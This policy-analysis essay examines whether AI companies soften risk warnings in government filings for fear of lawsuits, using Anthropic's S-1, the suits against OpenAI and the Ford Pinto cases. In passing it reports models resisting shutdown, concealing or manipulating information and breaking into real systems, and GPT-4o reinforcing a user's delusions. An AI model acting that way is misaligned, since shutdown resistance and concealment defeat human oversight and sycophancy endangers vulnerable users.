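Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. This should make a company more afraid of lawsuits, because it would have to pay any uninsured judgment itself. Even when insurance is available, California doesn't allow it to cover punitive damages.

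### What Anthropic expects its warnings to cost

Anthropic warned in one of its risk factors that its own public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). This supports the third premise of the liability explanation, that companies know a statement of danger can raise their legal costs.

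The acknowledgment is weaker support for the first premise, that filings carry more legal weight than interviews. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic wrote about its public statements in general, which would include podcasts and essays as well as letters to agencies. The company also knew about this danger when it published the S-1, and still included sentences that plaintiffs could quote.

Anthropic's IPO filing also described political risk. The company wrote that its policy positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, citing Politico). It listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic said it expected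 to keep speaking out on AI policy despite these risks.

The political backlash had already begun, while the quoted warning was about lawsuits that might happen. This supports the explanation that companies keep their consultation filings mild to suit the officials who read them. But politicians also react to interviews, and Anthropic's worst dispute was not about its warnings. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit every lawful government use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

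### The S-1 and the March 2025 filing

Anthropic wrote both documents for a federal agency and knew that the public would be able to read them.

| | Answer to the White House, March 2025 | S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Space available | 15 pages at most | No limit; Anthropic used 335 pages |
| Extinction | Not mentioned | A concern that people inside and outside the company had raised |
| Loss of control | A request for a study of how to keep control of AI agents | Models could act harmfully "at scale"; some had resisted shutdown |
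| Biological weapons | "Concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "Meaningful assistance" from the most capable models |
| Legal penalty for leaving out a material risk | Almost none | Buyers of the shares can sue |

The two documents treat biological weapons similarly but differ on extinction and loss of control. The page limit cannot explain this difference, because the sentence about extinction would easily have fitted into the 2025 filing.

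The gap of nineteen months is a bigger problem for the comparison, because AI advanced a great deal between the two dates. Anthropic's March 2026 filing on AI agents and the version of its prospectus that Reuters saw six months later are closer in time. That version already contained the warning about existential risks, according to the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). In March, the company's examples of harmful agents involved deleted emails and a calendar invitation. In the prospectus, it wrote about models that resist shutdown and "conceal or manipulate information". Anthropic already knew about the risk of extinction in March, since Amodei had signed the one-sentence statement about it in 2023.

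The liability explanation can still hold if lawyers' incentives differ from document to document, but the comparison refutes its simplest version, in which lawyers play down danger in every formal document. A lawyer who thinks only about lawsuits will include a warning if the company expects to lose more in shareholder lawsuits by leaving it out than in injury lawsuits by including it.

Suppose *C* is $1.1 million, as in the earlier arithmetic, and that omitting the warning from an S-1 adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that the company loses $10 billion to shareholders' claims. *S* is then $10 million, which is more than *C*, so the lawyer includes the warning. In a consultation filing, *S* is close to zero and *C* is still $1.1 million, so the lawyer leaves the warning out.

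The weakness of this defense is that *C* measures only the added cost. A milder sentence in a letter to an agency adds little for a plaintiff who can already quote Amodei's estimate, so *C* was probably small for Anthropic even in March 2025. Since October 2026, plaintiffs have also been able to quote the S-1. If Anthropic still leaves extinction out of a consultation filing in 2027, fear of creating evidence will be a poor explanation for the omission.

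The incentives could also differ for reasons unrelated to injury law. The rules for selling shares required Anthropic to describe material risks, while the White House asked how to sustain American dominance. If *S* is zero, even a small disadvantage to mentioning extinction, such as annoying the officials who read the filing, would be enough to keep the subject out.

### Are risk factors just boilerplate?

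A skeptic can reply that the S-1 is weak evidence of candor because risk factors are meant to protect the company. Lawyers list everything that could go wrong so that shareholders cannot complain later. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a long list of risks before going public.

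The skeptic is right about length, since a company can evidently write a long risk section without selling anything that could cause human extinction. According to a count in Mills's article, Anthropic used 69,800 words in its risk factors and Meta used 15,600, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400.

The account of the four models that broke into real systems is harder to dismiss as boilerplate, because it applies only to Anthropic, while most boilerplate would be equally true of any competitor. Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", wording that suggests lawyers had in mind the Alphabet and Facebook rulings on risks that had already materialized.

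The sentence about extinction is closer to boilerplate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who follows the company, complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an everyday problem. He thinks the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound as much like a normal business as possible. On his reading, Anthropic softened its claims for investors too, for commercial reasons. But in a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders presented avoiding AI's dangers as one of the main reasons they started the company, so some talk of danger helped to sell the shares.

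Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic counted harms only as costs to itself. For example, it mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentioned workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He accurately describes what an S-1 is for, but a statement about harm to the company can still help an injured plaintiff. By warning investors about the cost of a weapon made with its models, Anthropic showed that it recognized someone might make one.

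Even if the risk factors are boilerplate, they count against the liability explanation. If lawyers wrote the sentence about extinction to protect the company, they decided that publishing it was safer than omitting it. They evidently did not think it would be so damaging in an injury case that it had to stay out of every document.

More evidence about their reasoning may become available. The SEC requires a company to publish its confidential drafts before pitching its shares to investors, and later releases its staff's comments and the company's replies. The drafts could show when the sentence about extinction first appeared, and the comments and replies could show whether the SEC asked for changes to it.

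### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns the AI developer xAI and prepared its own share sale in the first half of 2026. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors in its prospectus, which ran to more than 250 pages. Musk has said in interviews that AI could destroy humanity, and has put the chance at 10 to 20 percent. But Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors, which implies that SpaceX did not.

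Under the same securities rules, one company warned investors about extinction and another apparently did not, although leaders of both talk about it. The rules leave companies a choice because a lawyer can reasonably argue that extinction is too speculative to be material. SpaceX might also argue that AI is only part of its business, though a catastrophe on that scale would ruin the rest of its business too.

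SpaceX warned investors that some features of products already in use could lead to lawsuits and put off advertisers, because people might see the results as exploitative, harassing or discriminatory. This is the opposite of the prediction that companies mute statements about current products more than statements about the distant future. A simple explanation from securities law is that lawsuits over an existing product are more likely to cost shareholders money than a global catastrophe is.

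OpenAI has not published an S-1. On June 8, 2026, it announced that it had submitted one confidentially, saying it expected the news to leak (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a share sale that year and cited the work needed on safety and alignment. By December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had expected, so safety may not have been the only reason to wait.

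What OpenAI has told private investors hints at what it might write in a government filing. For years, the company displayed a notice on its website advising them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play after human-level AI arrived. The notice was unusually blunt about the risk of losing money, but it did not mention danger to anyone other than investors.

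An OpenAI S-1 would be a more useful test than Anthropic's. OpenAI's consultation filings became much milder between 2024 and 2025, and the company faces lawsuits from the families of ChatGPT users. If OpenAI warned investors about catastrophe while its letters to agencies stayed mild, the contrast would be sharper than Anthropic's, because Anthropic had already told the White House about biological weapons.

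### Whether Anthropic's leaders went quiet before the sale

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1. It made the announcement under SEC Rule 135, which lets a company give brief notice of a planned offering without making an offer to sell. If the legal limits on publicity before a share sale made Anthropic's leaders more cautious in talking about danger, we would expect them to have issued fewer or weaker warnings between the announcement and the listing in November.

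Their earlier statements were already careful in tone. In the January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that humanity was entering a "rite of passage" that would test it as a species. He also rejected "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and criticized people who used sensational language about that risk in 2023 and 2024.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a long section on catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Most of its main claims were reassuring. Anthropic judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and thought it very unlikely that its models had severe misalignment it had missed. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that the models might be better at acting covertly than it believed. The report is weak evidence of how willing the company's leaders were to speak about risk, because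 SB 53 already required large developers to publish summaries of such assessments.

The September statements are more informative. Ortutay reports Amodei's warning that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Amodei also published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for the industry to pace its development. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had recently resigned from Anthropic, warned publicly that AI could end humanity, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's head of alignment quickly agreed that AI might kill everyone. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing humans within a decade at more than 10 percent.

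There is one clear example of muting. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a post by Nate Soares, a critic of the AI companies, describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high". That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 10 to 25 percent, unless Amodei had become more optimistic or considers such odds low.

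Amodei's dislike of doom-laden language, which predates the draft S-1, explains this pattern better than the publicity rules do. A securities lawyer worries most about remarks that could stir up interest in the shares. Amodei's claim that AI may soon be powerful enough to seize the internet comes closer to that than a plain "yes" to Cooper's question would have, yet he avoided only the plain answer.

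These examples come mostly from one month, and journalists and critics picked them because they were striking. A proper test would collect every interview and essay by Anthropic's leaders in 2026, have readers who don't know the dates rate the warnings, and compare the months before and after June 1. It would also need a comparison group, because alarming events in the summer gave everyone more to warn about. Google DeepMind's leaders would be suitable because their parent company was already listed, but OpenAI's would not, because OpenAI submitted its own draft S-1 a week after Anthropic. On this evidence, preparing to sell shares did not stop Anthropic from warning about risks, although it may have made Amodei more evasive about extinction.

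### The annual reports of listed companies

Most of the largest AI developers have been public companies for years, so their 10-Ks give a longer record. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these annual reports from over 7,000 companies for statements about AI risk. The share of companies that mentioned any such risk rose from 4 percent in 2020 to over 43 percent in 2024. Companies wrote most often about legal and competitive risks. They increasingly mentioned harms to society, such as fraud and cyberattacks, but many of the statements were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

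The increase shows that companies added AI to their risk factors as the technology spread and the SEC warned them about misleading claims, not that they became franker about serious danger. The study relies on keywords, so a bank worried about falling behind its competitors counts as mentioning AI risk, just as a developer worried about biological weapons would. Most of the 7,000 companies use AI rather than build it, and have no special knowledge of what advanced models might do.

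The AI developers' own annual reports describe familiar harms. In its 10-K for 2024, Alphabet warned that its AI tools could have unintended consequences for human rights, privacy and employment. Microsoft wrote in its report for the same fiscal year that AI systems might produce offensive, illegal or inaccurate content, and that poor practices could harm individuals or society. Meta listed problems such as misinformation, bias and copyright infringement. In an article carried by The Straits Times, Reuters found that few if any public companies had told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

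Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have more users than Anthropic and were far richer in 2024, and they said less to investors about catastrophic risk. This fits the prediction that companies with more exposure mute their risk claims more. At Alphabet, Hassabis and his researchers have warned of harm to humanity, but the company included no such warning in its 10-K and said little more about it in its 2025 consultation filing.

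Omitting a risk from a 10-K is legally safer than omitting it from an S-1. After *Macquarie*, private investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue over a risk that an annual report simply omits. However, a listed company that registers new shares or bonds usually makes its latest 10-K part of the offering documents, and buyers can then sue over omissions under Section 11. A developer with a large advertising or software business may also consider catastrophic AI risk less material than Anthropic does, because AI models provide only part of its income. Alphabet's executives and directors, who sign its annual report, also rarely discuss extreme risks in public.

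Legal exposure also doesn't explain the contrast between Anthropic and SpaceX, since both were selling shares to the public for the first time under the same rules. They differed more in what they were offering investors. Anthropic sold shares partly by presenting its concern about danger as a reason to trust it with the technology, so a warning about extinction suited its pitch. The same warning would have helped SpaceX much less, because its investors were putting money into rockets and satellites as well as a chatbot.

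## Which statements plaintiffs have used against AI companies

Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk might turn up in litigation, as OpenAI's already have. Four complaints from 2025 and 2026 name OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants, and in each, the plaintiffs' lawyers present what they regard as proof that OpenAI knew its products were dangerous.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco after their 16-year-old son, Adam, killed himself in April 2025. Two more suits followed in the same court. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier sues over the July 2025 death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. The plaintiff in *Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) is Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he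 was Jesus for weeks before the attempt. Adam, Alice and Lines had all been using GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

Florida's Attorney General filed a broader suit, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI*, on June 1, 2026. The state blames ChatGPT for suicides, shootings, addiction and weakened critical thinking, and asks for damages, civil penalties and court orders.

These are allegations, and the plaintiffs' lawyers picked the quotations to look damning. The complaints are good evidence of which statements plaintiffs find useful, but not of which ones a judge will let a jury hear.

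### Counting the quotations

The table counts quotations from OpenAI, its leaders, its testers, and its current and former staff and directors. A quotation counts if the sentence around it describes a danger of AI or a failing in OpenAI's safety work. The table excludes reassurances, remarks about money, and general complaints about Altman's honesty. Multiple quotations from one document, or from one person on one occasion, count once per complaint. The count covers the factual allegations and the claims about product defects and missing warnings. For the Raine family, it uses the original complaint. The last column removes repeats between complaints.

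| Source of the statement | Florida | Raine | Carrier | Lines | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's interviews and talks | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Altman's personal blog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI's posts and published rules | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Technical reports and system cards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Social media posts | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Internal emails, messages and meetings | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
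| Staff, testers and former directors outside court | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Testimony to Congress | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Consultation filings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 32 |

Some of these choices required judgment, and another reader might reach totals a few higher or lower. The three California suits are also not independent, because the nonprofit Tech Justice Law worked on all of them and long passages in the Carrier and Lines complaints are nearly identical.

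The zero counts depend less on judgment. No lawyer quoted a consultation filing or Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate committee, in which he said his worst fear was that the industry would do significant harm to the world.

### Extinction in the Florida complaint

Florida's lawyers draw heavily on Altman's general warnings about AI. They quote a 2015 interview in which he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and a blog post from the same year about a superhuman machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. They also cite his remark that an AI might design new pathogens, and his account of the guns, gold and gas masks he keeps in case AI attacks. They take the phrase "human extinction" from a *New Yorker* article; OpenAI had used it when announcing a research team on controlling very capable AI.

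The Florida Attorney General uses these remarks in two ways in the complaint. One is to make Altman look callous, by writing that Altman can plan for the risks to himself but "cannot be bothered to consider the safety of people in Florida". Talk of extinction could therefore turn a jury against the company even in an ordinary injury case, as a defender of the liability explanation would expect.

Florida also uses the statements in its other claim, that ChatGPT has a defective design. One test for a defect is whether a design's risks outweigh its benefits, and Florida counts extinction among the risks because the defendants themselves predicted it. The complaint's next paragraph begins "More immediately" and turns to self-harm, violence and addiction, which, unlike extinction, have already happened to people in Florida.

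OpenAI's lawyers have good replies to Altman's two remarks from 2015. He made both before OpenAI was founded that December, so they are hardly the company's statements. They also concern a hypothetical superhuman machine rather than a consumer chatbot.

The families' lawyers did not quote Altman's warnings about extinction, although these were famous and easy to find. The Raine complaint contains no quotation about extinction, and the closest statement in the other two complaints is testimony in which Musk called OpenAI's pursuit of profit an existential safety risk. The lawyers had to show that OpenAI could have foreseen a particular death, and they evidently thought they had better evidence for that.

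Florida has an extra reason to collect proof of what OpenAI knew. Its consumer protection law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state says that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

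### What OpenAI published about its own products

OpenAI's technical reports and website posts create more legal risk for it than Altman's interviews because they describe particular models. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company warned that a model given unsafe input might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". The state uses this to argue that OpenAI had known for years that its product could advise criminals. The same passage introduces the extra training OpenAI used to reduce the problem, so the defense would want the jury to see the whole passage.

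Many of the other published statements came too late to prove what OpenAI knew before the injury.

| Statement | Date | Used in | Earlier than the injury in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 can give advice on crimes | March 2023 | Florida | All three California cases |
| Research linking emotional use of ChatGPT with loneliness | March 21, 2025 | Lines | All three |
| GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | April 29, 2025 | All four | Carrier |
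| People use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" (Altman) | July 2025 | Raine, Carrier, Lines | None |
| GPT-4o's scores in longer conversations | August 7, 2025 | Raine | None |
| Safeguards work better in short exchanges | August 26, 2025 | Lines | None |
| Share of users showing signs of crisis | October 27, 2025 | Lines | None |

A late statement can still help to show that a danger was discoverable. In August 2025 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 that included test results for GPT-4o. GPT-4o responded safely every time testers sent it a single harmful request about self-harm instructions, but only 73.5 percent of the time in conversations with several turns. The Raine family's lawyers argue that OpenAI designed the product for long conversations but tested it almost entirely on single questions. Their argument depends on the multi-turn test having been available before GPT-4o's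 launch, and the system card's date does not show whether it was.

The statement about overly supportive answers is the only one that all four complaints quote. It best supports the Carrier case, because OpenAI published it nine weeks before Alice Carrier died. It gives the Raine case little support, because it explained a problem with an update from late April 2025, and Adam Raine had died on April 11. Even in the Carrier case, OpenAI can reply that it withdrew the update within days, although *Carrier v. OpenAI* alleges that later versions kept features that made users dependent.

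The three California complaints take Altman's "therapist" remark further out of context. They combine it with his words "we haven't figured that out yet" as evidence that he knew vulnerable people were at risk. He was talking to the podcaster Theo Von about privacy. The law protects what a patient tells a therapist, and Altman's point was that nobody had worked out similar protection for what people tell ChatGPT.

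The most detailed admissions are in *Lines v. OpenAI*. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though Lines's lawyers put the first number at about 800,000. The lawyers also cite OpenAI's finding that a model's answers met the company's standards only 27 percent of the time in difficult mental health conversations, and infer that GPT-4o was probably failing in 73 percent of critical conversations. But OpenAI had tested a model later than GPT-4o, on conversations chosen to be hard.

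OpenAI published those figures two months after the Raine family sued, when it had good reason to expect more suits. Plaintiffs did use them, which supports the second premise of the liability explanation, that a specific statement of danger raises a company's expected legal costs. But that risk did not stop OpenAI from publishing the figures. It presented them alongside improvements to its models, perhaps because it thought disclosing a problem was safer once it had begun to fix it.

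Lines's lawyers also argue that the October update shows OpenAI could have prevented his delusions all along, because ChatGPT told him after the update that it could not impersonate a divine being. California does not allow evidence of a later repair to prove negligence, but its supreme court has held that this rule does not apply to strict liability, which Lines also claims.

The complaints also cite reassuring statements. Florida's fraud claim is based on OpenAI's advertising line that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". The state needs the company's knowledge of danger to show that this reassurance was false. Saying less about danger does little to protect a company from such a claim if it continues to advertise safety.

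### Insiders and the Musk trial

Staff, testers and former directors are the largest group in the table. Lawyers quote them mainly to argue that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. According to the complaints, Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to beat a Google announcement by a day, which left about a week for tests that should have taken months. An unnamed employee said colleagues had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team working on how to control very capable AI, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

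Some of this evidence would be hard to put before a jury. A newspaper's quotation from an anonymous employee is hearsay unless the plaintiff can show who the speaker was and that the rules allow it. The exception for employees' statements does not cover what people say after they leave, such as former director Helen Toner's remarks on a podcast. Plaintiffs' lawyers would have to call many of these people as witnesses.

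One quotation may also be about the wrong product. The Carrier and Lines complaints quote a tester as calling the shortened testing of GPT-4o "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster". Both complaints cite a *Financial Times* article from April 2025, eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, in which the tester was working on a later model, o3.

The Musk trial gave plaintiffs sworn testimony from named witnesses. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had sued over its change from a nonprofit into a business. At the trial in spring 2026, Toner testified that Altman launched a version of GPT-4 without review by the company's safety board. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. By June 11, Carrier's lawyers had included both statements in her complaint. If a witness cannot testify again, California allows her earlier testimony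 to be used against a party that had the chance and a similar motive to cross-examine her. OpenAI was a defendant in both Musk's and Carrier's cases.

In Musk's own suit, his lawyers used Altman's old warnings differently, to show how Altman had won Musk's support by professing to share his fears and promising a nonprofit that would take them seriously. Their first complaint, in February 2024, quoted the 2015 blog post that Florida later used, in which Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Whether AI was in fact dangerous hardly mattered to their argument. A warning can thus create legal trouble as evidence of a broken promise, a risk that falls outside injury law.

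The trial also made public a private diary kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Florida quotes an entry in which he asks himself what would "take me to $1B", and uses it to argue that profit came before safety. Careful wording in letters to agencies does not protect a company from this kind of evidence.

### Tying the knowledge to Altman

The California plaintiffs all ask for punitive damages, so they have to connect a conscious disregard of safety to someone near the top of the company. They rely mostly on Altman's actions. *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways GPT-4o could cause harm, and the other two complaints repeat the allegation. The plaintiffs also use his statements as support. When Leike complained about safety, Altman replied publicly that "we have a lot more to do". On the day Adam Raine died, Altman told a TED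 audience that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by releasing them while the stakes are "relatively low".

Neither remark is a warning about catastrophe. The TED remark may be the most useful to a plaintiff because it downplays the danger, and a lawyer can contrast it with a death.

Florida's complaint mostly "reserves the right" to seek punitive damages. State law generally requires a plaintiff to show the judge some evidence supporting punitive damages before adding a claim for them. If Florida tries to add one, the judge will have to decide whether statements and decisions like these are enough. That ruling would test their legal weight more directly than anything in a complaint.

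The Raine case also includes evidence that makes executives' statements less important. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. A record that the company's own system had detected this user's distress is much more directly relevant to the injury than any general statement about AI.

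### OpenAI's defense and an early ruling

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI cited its testing and published safety scores. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those two arguments concern causation and care, so they can succeed even if OpenAI knew that chatbots posed some risk to people in distress.

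The Carrier and Lines complaints cite a California statute that bars developers from using another defense, that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The dispute then focuses more on what the company could foresee and which precautions it took, and the company's own statements matter more as evidence of both.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. She also let a claim against Google proceed, based on allegations that Google knew from its own research that the underlying technology was dangerous. Like Kumar in the Cruise case, she took the allegations as true at that early stage. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the research.

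### Why the filings are missing

The fifth prediction was that plaintiffs would use filings more than interviews. In these four complaints, they used interviews and talks eight times and never used filings.

The softer language in OpenAI's 2025 letters could explain why nobody quoted them, but it doesn't explain why the lawyers passed over the earlier filings. OpenAI's June 2023 filing to NTIA mentioned self-harm tests, which would have helped the Raine family's case. That filing predates Adam's death by nearly two years and is older than most of the evidence the family's lawyers chose. OpenAI's February 2024 letter to NIST discussed catastrophic risks and would have suited Florida's complaint very well.

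The lawyers may not have known about these documents. Florida's complaint relies heavily on journalism, citing one *New Yorker* article more than 20 times, and few reporters write about agency dockets. Some lawyers may also have avoided filings because quoting them invites an argument about petitioning immunity. OpenAI's filings could still appear as exhibits after the complaint stage. In the opioid litigation, the dispute over lobbying evidence came shortly before trial.

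The subject of the suits also matters. All four concern emotional dependence, suicide or individual acts of violence rather than catastrophes, while the companies' filings dealt mostly with weapons, cyberattacks and national security. If someone used Claude in a biological attack, Anthropic's March 2025 letter to the White House and the system card that preceded it would be obvious exhibits.

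## Cases from the car and tobacco industries

The complaints against OpenAI show what plaintiffs' lawyers cite at the start of a case. The cases against Ford and the big cigarette makers went through trial, after discovery had given plaintiffs access to the companies' files. Companies in both industries had also written or spoken to the government about the dangers in dispute.

### Ford's arithmetic for the regulator

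In 1973 two Ford employees, Ernest Grush and Carol Saunby, calculated whether preventing fuel leaks in vehicle rollovers was worth the cost. Ford prepared their memo for NHTSA, the road safety regulator, as part of its case against stricter fuel-system rules, so the memo's purpose was similar to that of a modern consultation filing. The memo covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States and did not single out the Pinto, the small Ford that people now associate with it. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the calculations.

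| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burns avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Cost of modifying vehicles | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The change would have cost almost three times as much as it saved. That result depends heavily on the value of $200,000 per death, which NHTSA had calculated in 1972, mostly from lost earnings. If Grush and Saunby had valued a death at more than about $689,000, the change would have been worth making. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that federal transport officials were by then using $9.1 million, or roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, which is enough to reverse the memo's conclusion.

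### What the jury in Grimshaw saw

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. The fuel tank burst and the Pinto caught fire. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. In 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the California Court of Appeal upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

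Grush and Saunby wrote their memo after this crash, so it could not show what Ford knew when it designed the car. Viscusi writes that plaintiffs used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous, but according to other accounts it never came into evidence. The appeals court relied on other documents to explain what Ford's managers knew.

| Exhibit | Date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 124 | September 1970 | Work toward Ford's reply to the government on a proposed fuel-system rule, noting that the Pinto would have the "most difficulty in achieving compliance" |
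| 82 | February 1971 | For a different model, about $10 a car to move the tank above the axle, or about $5 for a tank within a tank |
| 125 | April 1971 | A saving of $20.9 million from waiting until 1976 to add protection that cost $4 to $8 a car |

The jurors also watched film of a Pinto prototype leaking fuel after it hit a barrier at 21.5 miles per hour. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash tests, testified that senior managers knew the tank could rupture at low speeds and delayed cheap repairs to save money. Two vice presidents had attended the meeting where Exhibit 125 was discussed, which helped Grimshaw's lawyers argue that people near the top of the company knew of the danger.

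The appeals court criticized Ford for "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits". As the court described them, Exhibits 82 and 125 were about the price of parts and the savings from delay, and Exhibit 124 was about what it would take to meet the proposed rule. The court did not describe any of them as putting a value on a life, so its criticism may not have been about the Grush-Saunby memo, even though the phrase fits the memo well. The size of the award may also have had little to do with such a value. According to the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that had pressed for a Pinto investigation, the jurors wanted to take more than the $124 million that Ford had made on the car.

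Exhibit 124 is the most relevant of these documents to an AI company, because Ford's engineers wrote it while the company was deciding what to tell the government. An AI company's equivalent would be the test results and cost estimates that staff collect while drafting a filing, which remain in the company's files even if it softens the final version.

### What the public believed

About six months before the verdict, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) accused Ford of knowing that the Pinto was a firetrap and of calculating that paying burn victims would cost less than fixing the car. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), law professor Gary Schwartz compared this story with the evidence.

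Grush and Saunby studied rollovers, not the rear-end collisions that made the Pinto notorious, and they estimated losses to society, not what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Their memo also did not guide Ford's decisions about the Pinto. According to *Ford Pinto*, an online encyclopedia entry that quotes Schwartz and other researchers at length, Ford's recall staff first voted against a recall without knowing that any cost-benefit analysis existed.

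The public also overestimated the danger. Mother Jones gave 500 deaths as a conservative estimate, whereas NHTSA knew of 27 people who had died in Pintos that leaked fuel or burned after being hit from behind. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics paper by John Danley, gives the accident rates that Schwartz used. Pintos had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million on the road each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally and 6.8 for all vehicles.

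The Pinto's rate of fatal fires after rear-end collisions was about 22 percent higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against reading too much into this, partly because the comparison included the Volkswagen Beetle, which did not have its tank in the back. He thought it reasonable to hold Ford liable for some of these fires but found the punitive damages much harder to justify. Two weeks before the case went to the jury, California's supreme court had endorsed the risk-benefit test for defective design, which takes into account the cost of a safer design. A company could then be punished for writing down its own weighing of safety against cost.

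Schwartz pointed out that the appeals court's account also calls for some caution. The judges had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Grimshaw, and they did not mention Ford's main argument, that the other car had hit the Pinto at more than 50 miles per hour, a speed no fuel system of the time could have been expected to withstand.

In 1980 an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over another Pinto crash. The prosecutors could not get the internal documents they wanted into evidence, because the case had narrowed to whether Ford had been reckless in failing to repair the car or warn its owners after 1977. But hostile publicity had inflamed local feeling, according to Richard Epstein, a law professor writing at the time, and the trial had to move about 50 miles. Future jurors can read about a company's internal documents in a magazine even if a court later excludes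 them from evidence.

### Why the memo worried lawyers anyway

Ford prepared the memo as an analysis for a regulator and used the regulator's own value for a life, but the public took it as proof that Ford traded lives for money. A corporate lawyer in 1980 therefore had reason to fear the memo whether or not the Grimshaw jury had seen it.

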